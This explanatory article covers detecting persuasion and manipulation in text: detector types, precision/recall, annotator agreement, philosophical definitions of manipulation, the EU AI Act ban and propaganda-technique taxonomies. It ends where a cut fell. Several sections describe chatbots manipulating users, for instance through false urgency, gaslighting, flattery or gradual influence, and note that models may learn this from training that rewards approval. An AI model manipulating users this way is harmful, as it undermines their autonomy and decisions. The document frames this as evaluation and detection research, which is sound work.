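# Detecting persuasion and manipulation in text, and its use in AI safety and public health communication

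## Persuasion in text and how a detector is scored

Persuasion detection uses computer programs to find persuasive wording in text and identify the kind of persuasion. It is a branch of natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language, and takes most of its concepts from rhetoric and social psychology. A detector is any program that does this, such as a word list, a classifier trained on labelled examples, or a large language model (LLM) following written instructions.

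Three groups want a persuasion detector. Analysts of influence campaigns track organised efforts to mislead the public, and they have far more posts and articles than they can read. Evaluators of AI systems want to know how chatbots try to sway users. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), an audit of everyday conversations with AI models, used an LLM to label 6,000 conversations. Health communicators write about vaccines, smoking or screening, and want to see what a draft appeals to before they publish it. In *Persuasion Index*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) give all three uses as reasons for building their detector.

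A detector directly measures only how a text persuades. Whether the text is true, whether it manipulates and whether it changes anyone's mind are separate questions, so these users may learn less from a detector than they expect. Gong and colleagues say their scores describe a text's rhetoric, not whether its claims are true or its inferences valid.

### Persuasion, cues, techniques and spans

For detection purposes, persuasion is communication meant to change what someone believes, feels or does. Researchers most often borrow a narrower definition from the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe. *Must Read*, a survey of the field (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), gives it as a successful, intentional effort to influence another person's mental state through communication, while that person remains free to choose. A program that has only the text cannot check most of this, because success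 depends on the reader and freedom of choice depends on the situation. For example, someone told "you should sign today" can usually refuse a friend more easily than an employer. The broader definition requires neither success nor freedom of choice. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's ability to reason about the choice.

A persuasive cue is an observable feature of wording associated with persuasion, such as a statistic, a deadline or a fear word. A persuasion technique is a named way of persuading that a program or an annotator (a person who labels text) can mark. Examples are appeal to fear and false dilemma, which presents two options as if there were no others. Some techniques have no typical cue. For *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026), native speakers labeled parliamentary debates and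 social media posts with 25 techniques. The strawman, a slight distortion of an opponent's position, was among the hardest to spot. No single word identifies it, and an annotator has to remember what the opponent said earlier.

A span is the exact stretch of words that a label applies to. It can be one word or several sentences, and its length depends heavily on the technique. In *Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Code-Switched Social Media Text* (2023), a study of posts that mix two languages, the average span of loaded language was about 9 characters and the average appeal to fear was about 144.

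### Where the categories come from

Many lists of cues still follow Aristotle, who held that a speech persuades through its argument (*logos*), the character of the speaker (*ethos*) or the emotions of the hearer (*pathos*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* explains all three. Logos includes arguments that prove something and arguments that only seem to. Ethos is the competence, virtue and good will that speakers display in the speech itself, regardless of their reputation or actual virtue. Pathos works because emotion alters judgement, so an angry juror and a friendly one see the same act differently. All three can therefore show in the text itself. Aristotle's art of rhetoric can be used to argue for true or false positions, although he thought the true ones were easier to argue for.

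Modern psychology also describes how readers process persuasive messages. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's Elaboration Likelihood Model distinguishes a central route, where people weigh the arguments, from a peripheral route, where they rely on simple signals such as the speaker's credentials. Shelly Chaiken's Heuristic-Systematic Model similarly distinguishes systematic processing from heuristic processing, which relies on rules of thumb such as "experts can be trusted". Systematic processing takes effort, and Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015) write that it is unlikely unless a person is both able and motivated to do it.

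*Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) demonstrates the two routes in an experiment. At the University of Missouri, 145 students heard a recording in favour of a compulsory final exam. Half learned that the change might come the following year, when it could affect them, and half that it would come in ten years. The arguments were strong (statistics and data) or weak (opinions and anecdotes), and were attributed to either a commission under a Princeton professor or a high-school class. Students who might have to take the exam responded mainly to the quality of the arguments. The others responded mainly to the source, although the interaction between source and involvement only just reached statistical significance. *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) had earlier reported a similar pattern with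 a likable or unlikable speaker who gave two or six arguments. Petty and colleagues objected that the number of arguments can itself serve as a simple signal, so they gave every student eight arguments and varied their quality instead.

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) acknowledge that the two models have inspired most work on persuasion, but propose a single route instead of two. On either view, the effect of a cue depends on the reader. A detector can find the statistic in a message, but it cannot determine whether a given reader will examine the number or merely feel reassured by it.

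### A vaccination message in four versions

Each version of the message below pairs a true or false claim about the measles vaccine with a plain or pressuring ending, which helps keep wording and truth apart.

| | Plain wording | Pressuring wording |
|---|---|---|
| True claim | Two doses of the measles vaccine prevent about 97 of every 100 cases. Parents with questions can ask a nurse at the clinic. | Two doses of the measles vaccine prevent about 97 of every 100 cases. Don't be the parent who finds out too late. Decide today, before your child pays for it. |
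| False claim | The measles vaccine causes autism in about 3 of every 100 children. Parents with questions can ask a nurse at the clinic. | The measles vaccine causes autism in about 3 of every 100 children. Don't be the parent who finds out too late. Decide today, before your child pays for it. |

Large studies have found no link between the vaccine and autism, and the figure of 3 in 100 is made up. Both claims use a number in the same way, and the versions in each column have the same ending. A detector that responds to pressure in the wording should therefore give the same answer for both pressuring versions, and the same answer for both plain ones. If its answer changes between the rows, it is responding to something about the claim or the topic. The plain versions also contain a persuasive cue, the statistic.

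### Three kinds of detector

The oldest approach uses word lists and rules. Gong and colleagues count connectives such as "because" and "therefore" as signs of explicit reasoning, and use search patterns to find numbers and links. Rules can also describe sentence structure. *Decoding persuasion* (2024), a survey of detection methods, describes a system that defines one rhetorical figure, asking several questions in a row, as a sequence of question clauses. Anyone can trace a result back to the words that produced it. But word lists ignore context, so a list containing "today" matches both "decide today" and "you need not decide today".

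A trained classifier learns from text that people have labelled. Piskorski and colleagues built a simple baseline that breaks each span into runs of three to five characters and learns which runs go with which technique. Neural networks learn subtler patterns from the same kind of material, but usually without a clear explanation for any one decision. Either kind of classifier reproduces the habits of its annotators and has few examples to learn from when a technique is rare. The Piskorski corpus has 1,110 instances of loaded language and 74 of false equivalence.

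The newest kind of detector is a prompted LLM, which needs no training on the task. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026) gave four LLMs a one-sentence definition of persuasive text, roughly text that uses language in a specific way to influence the reader. All four vaccination messages arguably fit that definition, so the result depends largely on how the model interprets the word "persuasive". An LLM judge is an LLM that labels or scores text in place of a human annotator. Some researchers also ask LLM judges how persuasive a text is, which is a different task from naming its techniques. Bozdag and colleagues report one test in which models from 2025 or earlier matched human rankings of arguments only about 55% of the time, and another in which LLMs did about as well as human judges.

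Detectors also differ in what they return. For the true, pressuring message, a yes-or-no detector returns "persuasive". A multi-label detector returns a set of techniques, perhaps appeal to fear and appeal to time. A span detector marks "before your child pays for it" as the appeal to fear and "Decide today" as the appeal to time. Marked spans are the most useful output for a health communicator revising the draft, but they are also the hardest to get right.

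### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose that 100 paragraphs include 40 persuasive ones. A detector flags 50 paragraphs and is right about 35 of them, which leaves 15 false alarms and 5 misses. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 35 out of 50, or 0.70. Recall is the share of true cases that the detector finds, 35 out of 40, or 0.875. The F1 score combines them as a harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.70 × 0.875 ÷ 1.575 ≈ 0.78

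F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. A detector that flags all 100 paragraphs has a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.40. The ordinary average of those is 0.70, while F1 is 0.57. Because a detector can score 0.57 without distinguishing persuasive paragraphs from the rest, an F1 score means little unless it is compared with the score for flagging everything in the same data. That baseline falls as persuasive text becomes rarer, and so does precision.

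Many detectors let the user trade precision against recall. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) presents a tool that highlights sentences containing any of 23 persuasion techniques, with a slider that sets the minimum classifier confidence for highlighting. A higher minimum usually raises precision and lowers recall.

When a detector labels several techniques, its F1 scores can be averaged in two ways. Macro F1 weights each technique's score equally, while micro F1 pools every decision, so common techniques affect the result most. The browser tool has a macro F1 of 0.24 and a micro F1 of 0.42 across nine languages. The simple classifier of Piskorski and colleagues reaches a macro F1 of 0.19 and a micro F1 of 0.34 for Bulgarian, but only 0.04 and 0.11 for Russian, where it had the least training text. Narrower tasks are much easier. One system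 in *Decoding persuasion* separates exaggeration from literal statement with an F1 of 0.76.

### Agreement between annotators

All of these scores compare the detector's output with labels that people assigned. For the Slavic corpus, two annotators labelled each document, and a curator then checked and corrected the labels. If the annotators often disagree, the final labels partly reflect whose opinion prevailed.

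The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items on which two annotators give the same answer. It flatters them, because two people who both say yes most of the time will often coincide by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa can be low even when annotators usually agree. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of persuasion among AI agents, pairs of annotators judged whether an automatic scorer had labelled passages correctly. They gave the same answer on 75% of 208 findings, but kappa was only 0.19. Those figures imply chance agreement of about 69%, roughly what two people would reach if each independently approved 81% of the findings. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), neither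 annotator found any cases of one strategy, negative fabrication, so they agreed on every item and kappa was undefined.

Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure that also handles larger groups of annotators, and researchers commonly read a value above 0.8 as high agreement. For spans, gamma accounts for where annotators place each one. Agreement drops steeply as the annotation becomes finer. In *When Agents Persuade* (2026), annotators judged whether whole articles were propaganda and reached kappas of 0.81 and 0.85. In a trial for *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (2019), four annotators marked spans in six articles, and gamma was 0.34, or 0.31 when the technique also had to match. That corpus also has values as high as 0.76, but these compare each annotator with the final, consolidated version. A low F1 on spans may therefore be closer to human performance than a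 much higher F1 on whole articles.

Agreement depends on the annotators as well as the task. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which studies arguments that leave a step unstated (enthymemes), alpha ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 between batches under the same guidelines, mainly because different annotators worked on them. Researchers can also raise alpha by discarding items that annotators disagree on. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), which studies persuasive images, alpha was 0.15 on the original ratings and 0.29 after they were converted to yes or no. It rose to 0.50 after the researchers dropped every item without a 75% majority. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), a competition on texts that annotators label differently, found that F1 fell dramatically as agreement fell, so a detector tested only on the remaining items faces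 an easier task than it will in use.

Suppose a second annotator of the hundred paragraphs decides that 6 of the 15 false alarms are persuasive. The same detector is now right on 41 of its 50 flags, there are 46 true cases, and F1 rises from 0.78 to 0.85. Differences in labeling alone could therefore produce a gap of that size between two detectors.

A program could still be more accurate than its annotators. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves an upper limit on annotators' average accuracy, assuming they tend to be right about the same items. If two annotators agree on 75% of items, their average accuracy is at most about 94%. A model could exceed that, but a score against their labels would not show it. Scoring is harder when no single label is right. If 60 of 100 readers see an appeal to fear in a sentence, the best possible answer still contradicts the other 40.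 *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) treats such disagreement as information about the text that sets a ceiling on attainable accuracy. Predicting each annotator's answers separately does not solve the problem, since *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found larger errors for annotators who disagreed more with the rest.

Often nobody has measured how well people agree with each other on the labels. In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026), an LLM labelled conversations about charitable giving with 41 strategies. The researchers merged these labels and existing human labels into three broad categories, and on those the LLM had a macro F1 of 0.70 and a kappa of 0.51 against the human labels. An expert who reviewed 100 of the detailed labels accepted 84, and most of the rest were mix-ups between similar strategies,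 such as emotional appeal and empathy appeal. No one has tested how well two people would agree using all 41 strategies, so it is unknown whether 84 is close to the best anyone could do.

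## Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Annotators who agree that a message contains an emotional appeal may still disagree about whether the appeal is manipulative, because that depends on whether it bypasses or weakens the reader's reasoning, not just on the wording. Philosophers disagree about how to define this precisely, which affects what a detector could find.

### Manipulation and its neighbours

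A surgeon who wants a hesitant patient to agree to an operation could influence the patient in several ways. In rational persuasion, the surgeon explains the evidence and leaves the patient to weigh it. In deception, the surgeon says the operation carries no risk while knowing that it does. In coercion, the surgeon makes a threat that leaves the patient no reasonable alternative, such as threatening to withdraw all other care. A nudge is a subtle, non-coercive influence meant to lead people to better choices, such as quoting a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% death rate. In a typical case of manipulation, the surgeon shows displeasure at any sign of refusal, so that the patient agrees in order to stay on good terms.

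*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) treats rational persuasion and manipulation as two forms of persuasion, and deception as a special case of manipulation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), Robert Noggle reviews the unresolved dispute over whether nudges are manipulative. Some defenders of nudges argue that a surgeon giving the odds of an operation has to put one figure first, so choosing the encouraging one is not manipulative. Noggle replies that passengers on a crowded train cannot avoid bumping into each other, but that does not excuse someone who shoves a rival out of the door to make him late for a job interview.

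Most definitions of manipulation fall into three families, none of which fits every case. Some philosophers define it as influence that bypasses reason. Taken literally, this includes subliminal messages but excludes guilt trips and nagging. If any non-rational influence counts, the definition becomes too broad and includes dressing up for an interview. Trickery accounts define manipulation as leading someone into a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or an unwarranted emotion. They fit gaslighting, which makes people doubt their own judgement, but not open nagging. Pressure accounts fit nagging and peer pressure but not misdirection. Several philosophers count either trickery or pressure as manipulation, which covers more cases but doesn't explain what those cases have in common.

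### Must manipulation be hidden, intended or harmful?

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence, which its target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Anne Barnhill (2014) offers a guilt trip as a counterexample. A father openly tells his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes to New York, and she cancels the trip. Klenk uses this case in *(Online) Manipulation* and separately argues that if manipulation must stay hidden, a salesman's appeal to a car buyer's pride stops being manipulation when the buyer sees through it, even though the salesman has done the same thing. Defenders could require only an attempt at concealment, but Klenk notes that Susser and colleagues reject that version. The guilt trip is a convincing counterexample, and it matters for detection because open pressure is more likely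 to show in the words.

Accounts of manipulation differ on what the manipulator must intend. Claudia Mills holds that manipulators know the reasons they offer are bad. Klenk requires only that they try to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether their method reveals reasons for it. He first called this attitude "carelessness", but renamed it "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation* because the earlier word suggested laziness more than scheming. Both accounts depend on the speaker's attitude, so the same sentence can be manipulative from one person and innocent from another, and it is unclear how to apply them to a chatbot. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid this problem by defining manipulative AI output through its means and likely effect. Such output exploits biases or misrepresents information, and is likely both to influence people and to damage the way they make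 decisions.

Under Barnhill's definition, manipulation makes people fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion, in ways that typically go against their self-interest. The word "typically" allows for exceptions, such as a case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy where a man manipulates a woman into keeping to her decision to leave an abusive partner. She benefits, but it would have been better to help her without manipulation. Philosophers commonly treat manipulation as a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it always counts against an act but other considerations can outweigh it. Shlomo Cohen disagrees, arguing that manipulation is not even typically bad, since small manipulations ease everyday social life.

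If manipulation is defined as influence that bypasses or weakens reasoning, it need not be hidden, be intentional or have a bad result. But applying this definition requires a way to tell when an emotional appeal weakens reasoning. Noggle proposed a useful test in 1996, in which a belief falls short of its ideal if it is false, attention if it dwells on something less relevant to the choice, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. Applying the test usually requires knowing facts about the situation as well as the text.

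### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues separate process harm, which comes from the way persuasion works, from outcome harm, which comes from what the person then believes or does. On their account, manipulation always causes process harm because it undermines a person's autonomy, though it may not cause outcome harm. Rational persuasion causes no process harm but can still lead to outcome harm, as it would if a chatbot gave someone sound reasons to eat more healthily and that person went on to develop an eating disorder.

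El-Sayed and colleagues concentrate on the process of persuasion for several reasons. Outcomes depend heavily on the person, so advice to count calories may help one user and harm another who is already underweight. The process is also easier to act on, because outcomes have many other causes. AI companies' policies have so far dealt mostly with outcomes, and long conversations give a chatbot time to adapt to a user and persuade in small steps. El-Sayed and colleagues also point to a wide consensus that manipulation is wrong in itself, and they expect it to lead to worse decisions. Cohen disagrees with the consensus. The expectation about decisions needs experimental support, and Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict its success in changing beliefs or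 behaviour.

The taxonomy has six mechanisms, ranked by their risk of process harm:

- **Higher risk:** deception, and manipulative strategies such as fearmongering and gaslighting.
- **Intermediate risk:** human-like presentation, building trust and rapport (including flattery), and changing how choices appear (including cherry-picking facts).
- **Lower risk:** personalisation. Fitting a sound argument to someone's interests leaves their reasoning intact, although personalisation can make other tactics more effective.

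El-Sayed and colleagues say that the ranking is not exact and that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice". For example, a fitness coach may cite good evidence and shame a client about their body in the same conversation.

### Eight manipulative cues

Akbulut and colleagues chose eight cues from this taxonomy for their tests after consulting outside experts. The definitions below are shortened versions of theirs. In the examples, which are invented, a chatbot urges someone to move their savings into a fund.

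| Cue | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to guilt | Making people feel that they have acted wrongly or harmed others, including by doing nothing | "Your parents went without for years, and you let their money sit idle." |
| Appeal to fear | Provoking excessive negative emotion by exaggerating real dangers or inventing new ones | "Anyone still holding cash next year will lose everything." |
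| Othering and maligning | Attributing negative traits to an out-group, or blaming a person or group unfairly | "Only the parasites who run the banks want you to keep a savings account." |
| Doubt of one's environment | Undermining confidence in information from surrounding people or institutions | "Your family and the newspapers will never tell you the truth about money." |
| Doubt of one's perception | Questioning someone's perspective, abilities or memory of events | "You agreed to this yesterday. You must be confused again." |
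| False promises | Tempting someone with a highly unlikely reward that the speaker cannot ensure | "Your money will double by spring, guaranteed." |
| Conformity pressure | Pressing someone to follow the norms of another person, a group or society | "Everyone at your office has switched. Do you want to be the odd one out?" |
| False urgency or scarcity | Pressing for a decision by stressing a short time limit or a limited supply | "Only three places are left, and the offer ends tonight." |

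Some of these definitions depend on facts outside the text. An appeal to fear counts only if it exaggerates or invents a danger, and a promise counts as false only if the reward is highly unlikely. To apply these definitions properly, a reader has to know how great the danger is or how likely the reward is.

Other definitions are broad enough to include fair statements. The definition of false urgency does not require the deadline to be false, so an accurate reminder that voter registration closes tonight could match it. Another definition covers questioning someone's recollection of events, which a friend does when rightly correcting a mistaken memory. The eight cues also leave out several tactics from the original taxonomy, including flattery, cherry-picking and false claims of expertise.

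### Can a text show manipulation?

The case for detecting manipulation in text has three premises:

1. Manipulation works through recognisable means, such as guilt trips and invented deadlines.
2. Those means leave traces in the wording.
3. The traces separate manipulation from legitimate appeals.

Some philosophers would deny that manipulative means can be recognised in general. Felicia Ackerman argues that no single feature is necessary or sufficient for manipulation, and Klenk holds that it depends on the manipulator's attitude. If either is right, every list of tactics will be incomplete, and each tactic on it will sometimes be innocent. Barnhill argues in later work that, for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the feature that prompted a complaint and asking whether it is a problem. People can recognise a guilt trip without a theory of manipulation.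 This is enough to justify a list of cues, provided nobody assumes that a text with none of them is free of manipulation.

The claim that manipulation leaves traces in wording is more convincing for pressure than for trickery. A guilt trip has to mention something to feel guilty about, but an omission leaves no words to mark, and a lie can look exactly like a true statement. A chatbot that shifts someone's view slightly in each of fifty messages might never write a message that looks suspicious on its own. If manipulation is hidden influence, the most successful cases may also be the hardest to find. An analyst who has the whole conversation, the relevant facts and the chatbot's instructions may easily see influence that the user does not notice, but this relies on evidence from outside the message itself.

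Separating manipulation from legitimate appeals is the hardest step, because both can use the same words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that graphic portrayals of the dangers of smoking are not obviously manipulative, even when they convey no new information. Making someone feel guilty may also be fair if they are about to do something seriously wrong. Defenders of detection can answer that careful definitions exclude fair appeals through words such as "excessive" and "unfairly", but applying those words takes judgement and facts from outside the text.

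Akbulut and colleagues give some evidence that manipulation is hard to identify. Their LLM judge was 94.8% accurate on clear examples with expert labels, but it matched human labels only 57.3% of the time on a harder set. That set was built from responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, so it left out obvious negatives. When experts labelled a small sample of the harder cases, they barely agreed with the judge (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15) and agreed with lay annotators slightly less than chance would predict (−0.046). The researchers write that the cues "lack precise linguistic markers". A detector can therefore help narrow the search for manipulation, but its label should not decide borderline cases.

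### Hard cases

The warning "Carbon monoxide has no smell and can kill you in your sleep, so fit an alarm" is true, and the fear it causes is proportionate to the danger, so it passes Noggle's test. It also doesn't meet the table's definition of an appeal to fear, because it doesn't exaggerate. A word list might still flag "kill". The same sentence about a harmless gas would be manipulative, so telling the two apart requires knowing whether the gas is dangerous.

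A calm lie poses the opposite problem. "The trial found no side effects" contains none of the eight cues, but it is deception if the writer knows it is false. El-Sayed and colleagues place deception in their highest risk group. Someone who had misread the trial could write the same sentence in good faith. A fact-checker can show that the claim is false, but showing that it is a lie requires evidence about what the writer knew.

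A one-sided selection of true facts will pass a fact check. Suppose a seller lists a fund's five good years and omits its two bad ones. El-Sayed and colleagues include cherry-picking in their taxonomy because it can draw attention away from more important facts. But every message leaves some facts out, and readers expect a campaign leaflet to favour its own side. The seller's list is much more troubling if the seller presents it as an impartial summary. A detector could find the omission only by comparing the list with a separate account of the fund's record.

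Flattery is insincere praise, but text alone does not show whether praise is sincere. "You clearly understand this better than most people" might be an honest compliment. It is easier to call manipulative when followed by "so you won't need to read the terms", because the praise then replaces a reason and discourages the reader from checking the terms. A detector that classifies each sentence separately would miss that connection.

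In the four vaccination messages from the previous section, the pressuring ending ("Don't be the parent who finds out too late") appeals to guilt, and "Decide today" matches the definition of false urgency, whether the claim before them is true or false. Whether the ending meets the definition of an appeal to fear, however, depends on that claim. After the false claim about autism, it does, because it warns of an invented danger. After the true claim, it refers to measles, a real danger, and whether it exaggerates depends on facts such as the local risk of infection. Strictly applied, the definition could give identical words different labels, which a detector that examines only wording cannot do.

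The plain message with the false claim has none of the eight cues, but it deceives parents and could lead them to refuse a vaccine that protects their child. The pressuring message with the true claim may cause some process harm while encouraging a good decision. Counting only the cues would make the pressuring message look worse.

### Manipulation in EU law

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from the same month, set out four conditions, all of which must hold:

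1. Someone places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They do so by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, which leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

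The Commission says the ban should be interpreted narrowly, partly because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The guidelines are not binding, and *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that each case needs its own assessment.

The European Commission takes a position on each of the philosophical disputes. It reads the EU AI Act's ban as covering both subliminal techniques, which work outside awareness, and manipulation that people notice but cannot resist. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the ban more narrowly, as aimed at influence that people do not notice. Under both readings, the ban can apply even if no human intended the manipulation. In the Commission's view, a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or from training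 that rewards human approval. Incidental manipulation falls outside the ban if the provider has taken appropriate precautions. The ban also requires significant harm.

The EU also has a voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) for companies that provide general-purpose models. Akbulut and colleagues describe both Article 5 and the code as defining harmful manipulation mainly through harmful outcomes. This slightly oversimplifies Article 5, which also makes the technique a condition. From the text alone, a detector can provide evidence about the technique but not about impaired decisions or significant harm. A chatbot reply full of false urgency is lawful under Article 5 if it is unlikely to cause significant harm. A calmly worded lie about a medicine could break the law even if it contains none of the eight cues.

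Akbulut and colleagues deliberately test for more than the law prohibits. Causing participants significant harm in an experiment would be unethical, and before release a model's behaviour is what evaluators can reliably observe. The AI Act leaves room for such work by exempting research and development before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions.

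## Lists of persuasion techniques and the systems that detect them

Most detectors are built to find persuasion techniques from a fixed list, such as appeal to fear. Users then decide whether a particular use is manipulative. Much of the work on these lists has been done in shared tasks, which are public competitions where teams build systems for the same job and the organisers score them on texts whose labels the teams have not seen.

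### From 18 techniques to 25

Early datasets labelled whole articles by publisher. *When Agents Persuade* describes one with about 51,000 news articles, in which every article from a website flagged for propaganda counted as propaganda. A classifier can do well on such data by learning to recognise the publisher.

In 2019, *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* introduced a list of 18 techniques and marked the spans where they occurred in 451 English articles. SemEval, a series of language-processing competitions, used a 14-technique version in 2020 and split the work into finding the spans and naming the technique in each. SemEval-2023 Task 3 expanded the list to 23 techniques in six groups and covered nine languages. *SlavicNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025) added false equivalence and appeal to pity for a competition in Bulgarian, Croatian,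 Polish, Russian and Slovene, bringing the current list to 25.

| Group | What the text does | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on reputation | Targets a person or group instead of the issue | Casting doubt, name calling, questioning the reputation, guilt by association, appeal to hypocrisy |
| Justification | Supports a claim with an appeal | Appeals to fear, authority, values and popularity; flag waving |
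| Simplification | Makes causes, consequences or choices look simpler than they are | False dilemma, false equivalence, causal oversimplification, consequential oversimplification |
| Distraction | Draws attention away from the issue | Whataboutism, strawman, appeal to pity, red herring |
| Call | Urges people to act or think in a certain way | Appeal to time, slogans, conversation killer |
| Manipulative wording | Uses loaded, vague or exaggerated language | Repetition, loaded language, exaggeration or minimisation, obfuscation |

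Other researchers use different lists. *Using LLMs for Pre-Annotation of Emotional Manipulation Techniques in a Low-Resource Language* (Butkienė, Šukys and colleagues, 2026) compares corpora with between 8 and 35 techniques. One Lithuanian corpus combines whataboutism, red herring and strawman into a single label, so readers can infer little about whataboutism alone from its scores for that label.

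### Labelling a short passage

Suppose that a local politician makes this (invented) speech:

> The minister wants to close four village clinics. This heartless plan comes from a man who has never even run a pharmacy. Every doctor in the county is against it. Either we stop him on Sunday, or our parents will die waiting for an ambulance. He says the clinics cost too much, but what about his new official car?

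The opening sentence only reports the minister's plan, so it gets no label. An annotator might label the rest as follows, using the definitions in the competition's guidelines, *Persuasion Technique Taxonomy used in the Shared Task*.

| Span | Technique | Definition, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| "heartless" | Loaded language | Emotionally charged words that make a claim seem valid |
| "a man who has never run so much as a pharmacy" | Casting doubt | Questioning someone's ability or credibility instead of answering the argument |
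| "Every doctor in the county is against it" | Appeal to authority | Resting a claim on the status of its source |
| | or appeal to popularity | Resting a claim on how many people agree with it |
| "Either we stop him on Sunday, or our parents will die waiting for an ambulance" | False dilemma | Presenting two options when there are more |
| "our parents will die waiting for an ambulance" | Appeal to fear | Promoting an idea by making the alternative frightening |
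| "what about his new official car?" | Whataboutism | Answering criticism with a counter-accusation that changes the subject |
| | or appeal to hypocrisy | Accusing someone of inconsistency on the same or a closely related subject |

Annotators could reasonably disagree about whether the mention of doctors is an appeal to authority or to popularity. Doctors are authorities on clinics, but "every doctor" also appeals to numbers, and under the guidelines the "everyone" in an appeal to popularity can mean the leading figures in a field. The official car is relevant if the debate is about public spending, which makes the charge one of hypocrisy, but it is a distraction if the debate is about health care.

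Many of the definitions do not depend on whether the text is true. An appeal to authority counts even if the authority is an expert, as long as the text relies on that person's status, and an attack on someone's reputation counts even if the accusation is accurate. To label simplification, however, an annotator has to know what the text leaves out. In the guidelines' example of a false dilemma, people must either take Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine or die, and an annotator has to know that there are other possibilities to recognise the problem.

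### How people labelled the corpora

The 2026 Slavic corpus by Piskorski and colleagues has 222 documents and 7,412 labelled spans. It contains Bulgarian and Polish debates, and Russian posts from the messaging service Telegram. The researchers chose controversial topics, and the share of sentences with at least one technique ranges from 46% in Polish to 59% in Russian. A detector's precision will therefore probably be lower on ordinary text.

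Agreement between annotators is usually moderate. Butkienė and colleagues had four experts independently label 1,000 Lithuanian online comments with 14 techniques, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.59 before they settled their differences. *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (Afroz, Vardhan and Akhtar, 2026) describes a dataset of Indian news articles in which nine annotators marked 3,922 spans. Treating one annotator's spans as predictions of another's gave an average F1 of 0.63. That check covered only 46 spans and deliberately included ambiguous cases, so agreement on typical articles may be higher.

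### Fine-tuning a transformer to mark spans

A transformer is a neural network that represents each word in the light of the words around it. Researchers often start with XLM-RoBERTa, a transformer that has already learned from text in about 100 languages, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on labelled examples. Rizgelienė, Zaranka and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer-Based Detection of Propaganda Techniques in a Low-Resource Language*, do this for Lithuanian news in the following steps:

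1. A program splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words.
2. The program converts the human labels into one tag per token. B marks the beginning of a span, I the inside, L the last token and O anything outside, while U marks a span of a single token. If an annotator marked "heartless plan" in "This heartless plan comes from", and each word is one token, the tags are O B L O O.
3. The transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the whole passage. The word "today" therefore gets different vectors in "decide today" and "you need not decide today".
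4. A new layer calculates a score for each possible tag. For token *i* with vector h*ᵢ*, the scores are z*ᵢ* = W h*ᵢ* + b, where W and b are numbers that the model learns. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities.
5. Training compares the probabilities with the correct tags. The loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability of its correct tag, so a confident mistake costs the most. Training adjusts W, b and the transformer's own weights to reduce the loss, over ten passes through the data.
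6. On a new text, the program joins neighbouring tags into spans.

Scoring gives partial credit for overlap. If the detector marks 30 characters and 20 of them fall within a 40-character span marked by a human annotator, precision is 0.67, recall is 0.50 and F1 is 0.57. XLM-RoBERTa had an F1 of 0.69, and a model trained only on Lithuanian had 0.72. The Lithuanian model's F1 fell to 0.65 when its tags showed only whether a token was inside a span, mostly because it marked too much text. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences could be due to chance.

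Those scores are for finding spans that contain any technique, without identifying which one. The tags can also include the technique's name, but with one tag per token, the words of a fear appeal inside a false dilemma cannot be labeled as both. Rizgelienė and colleagues therefore trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each technique and applied it to the sentences that contained spans.

### Prompting a language model

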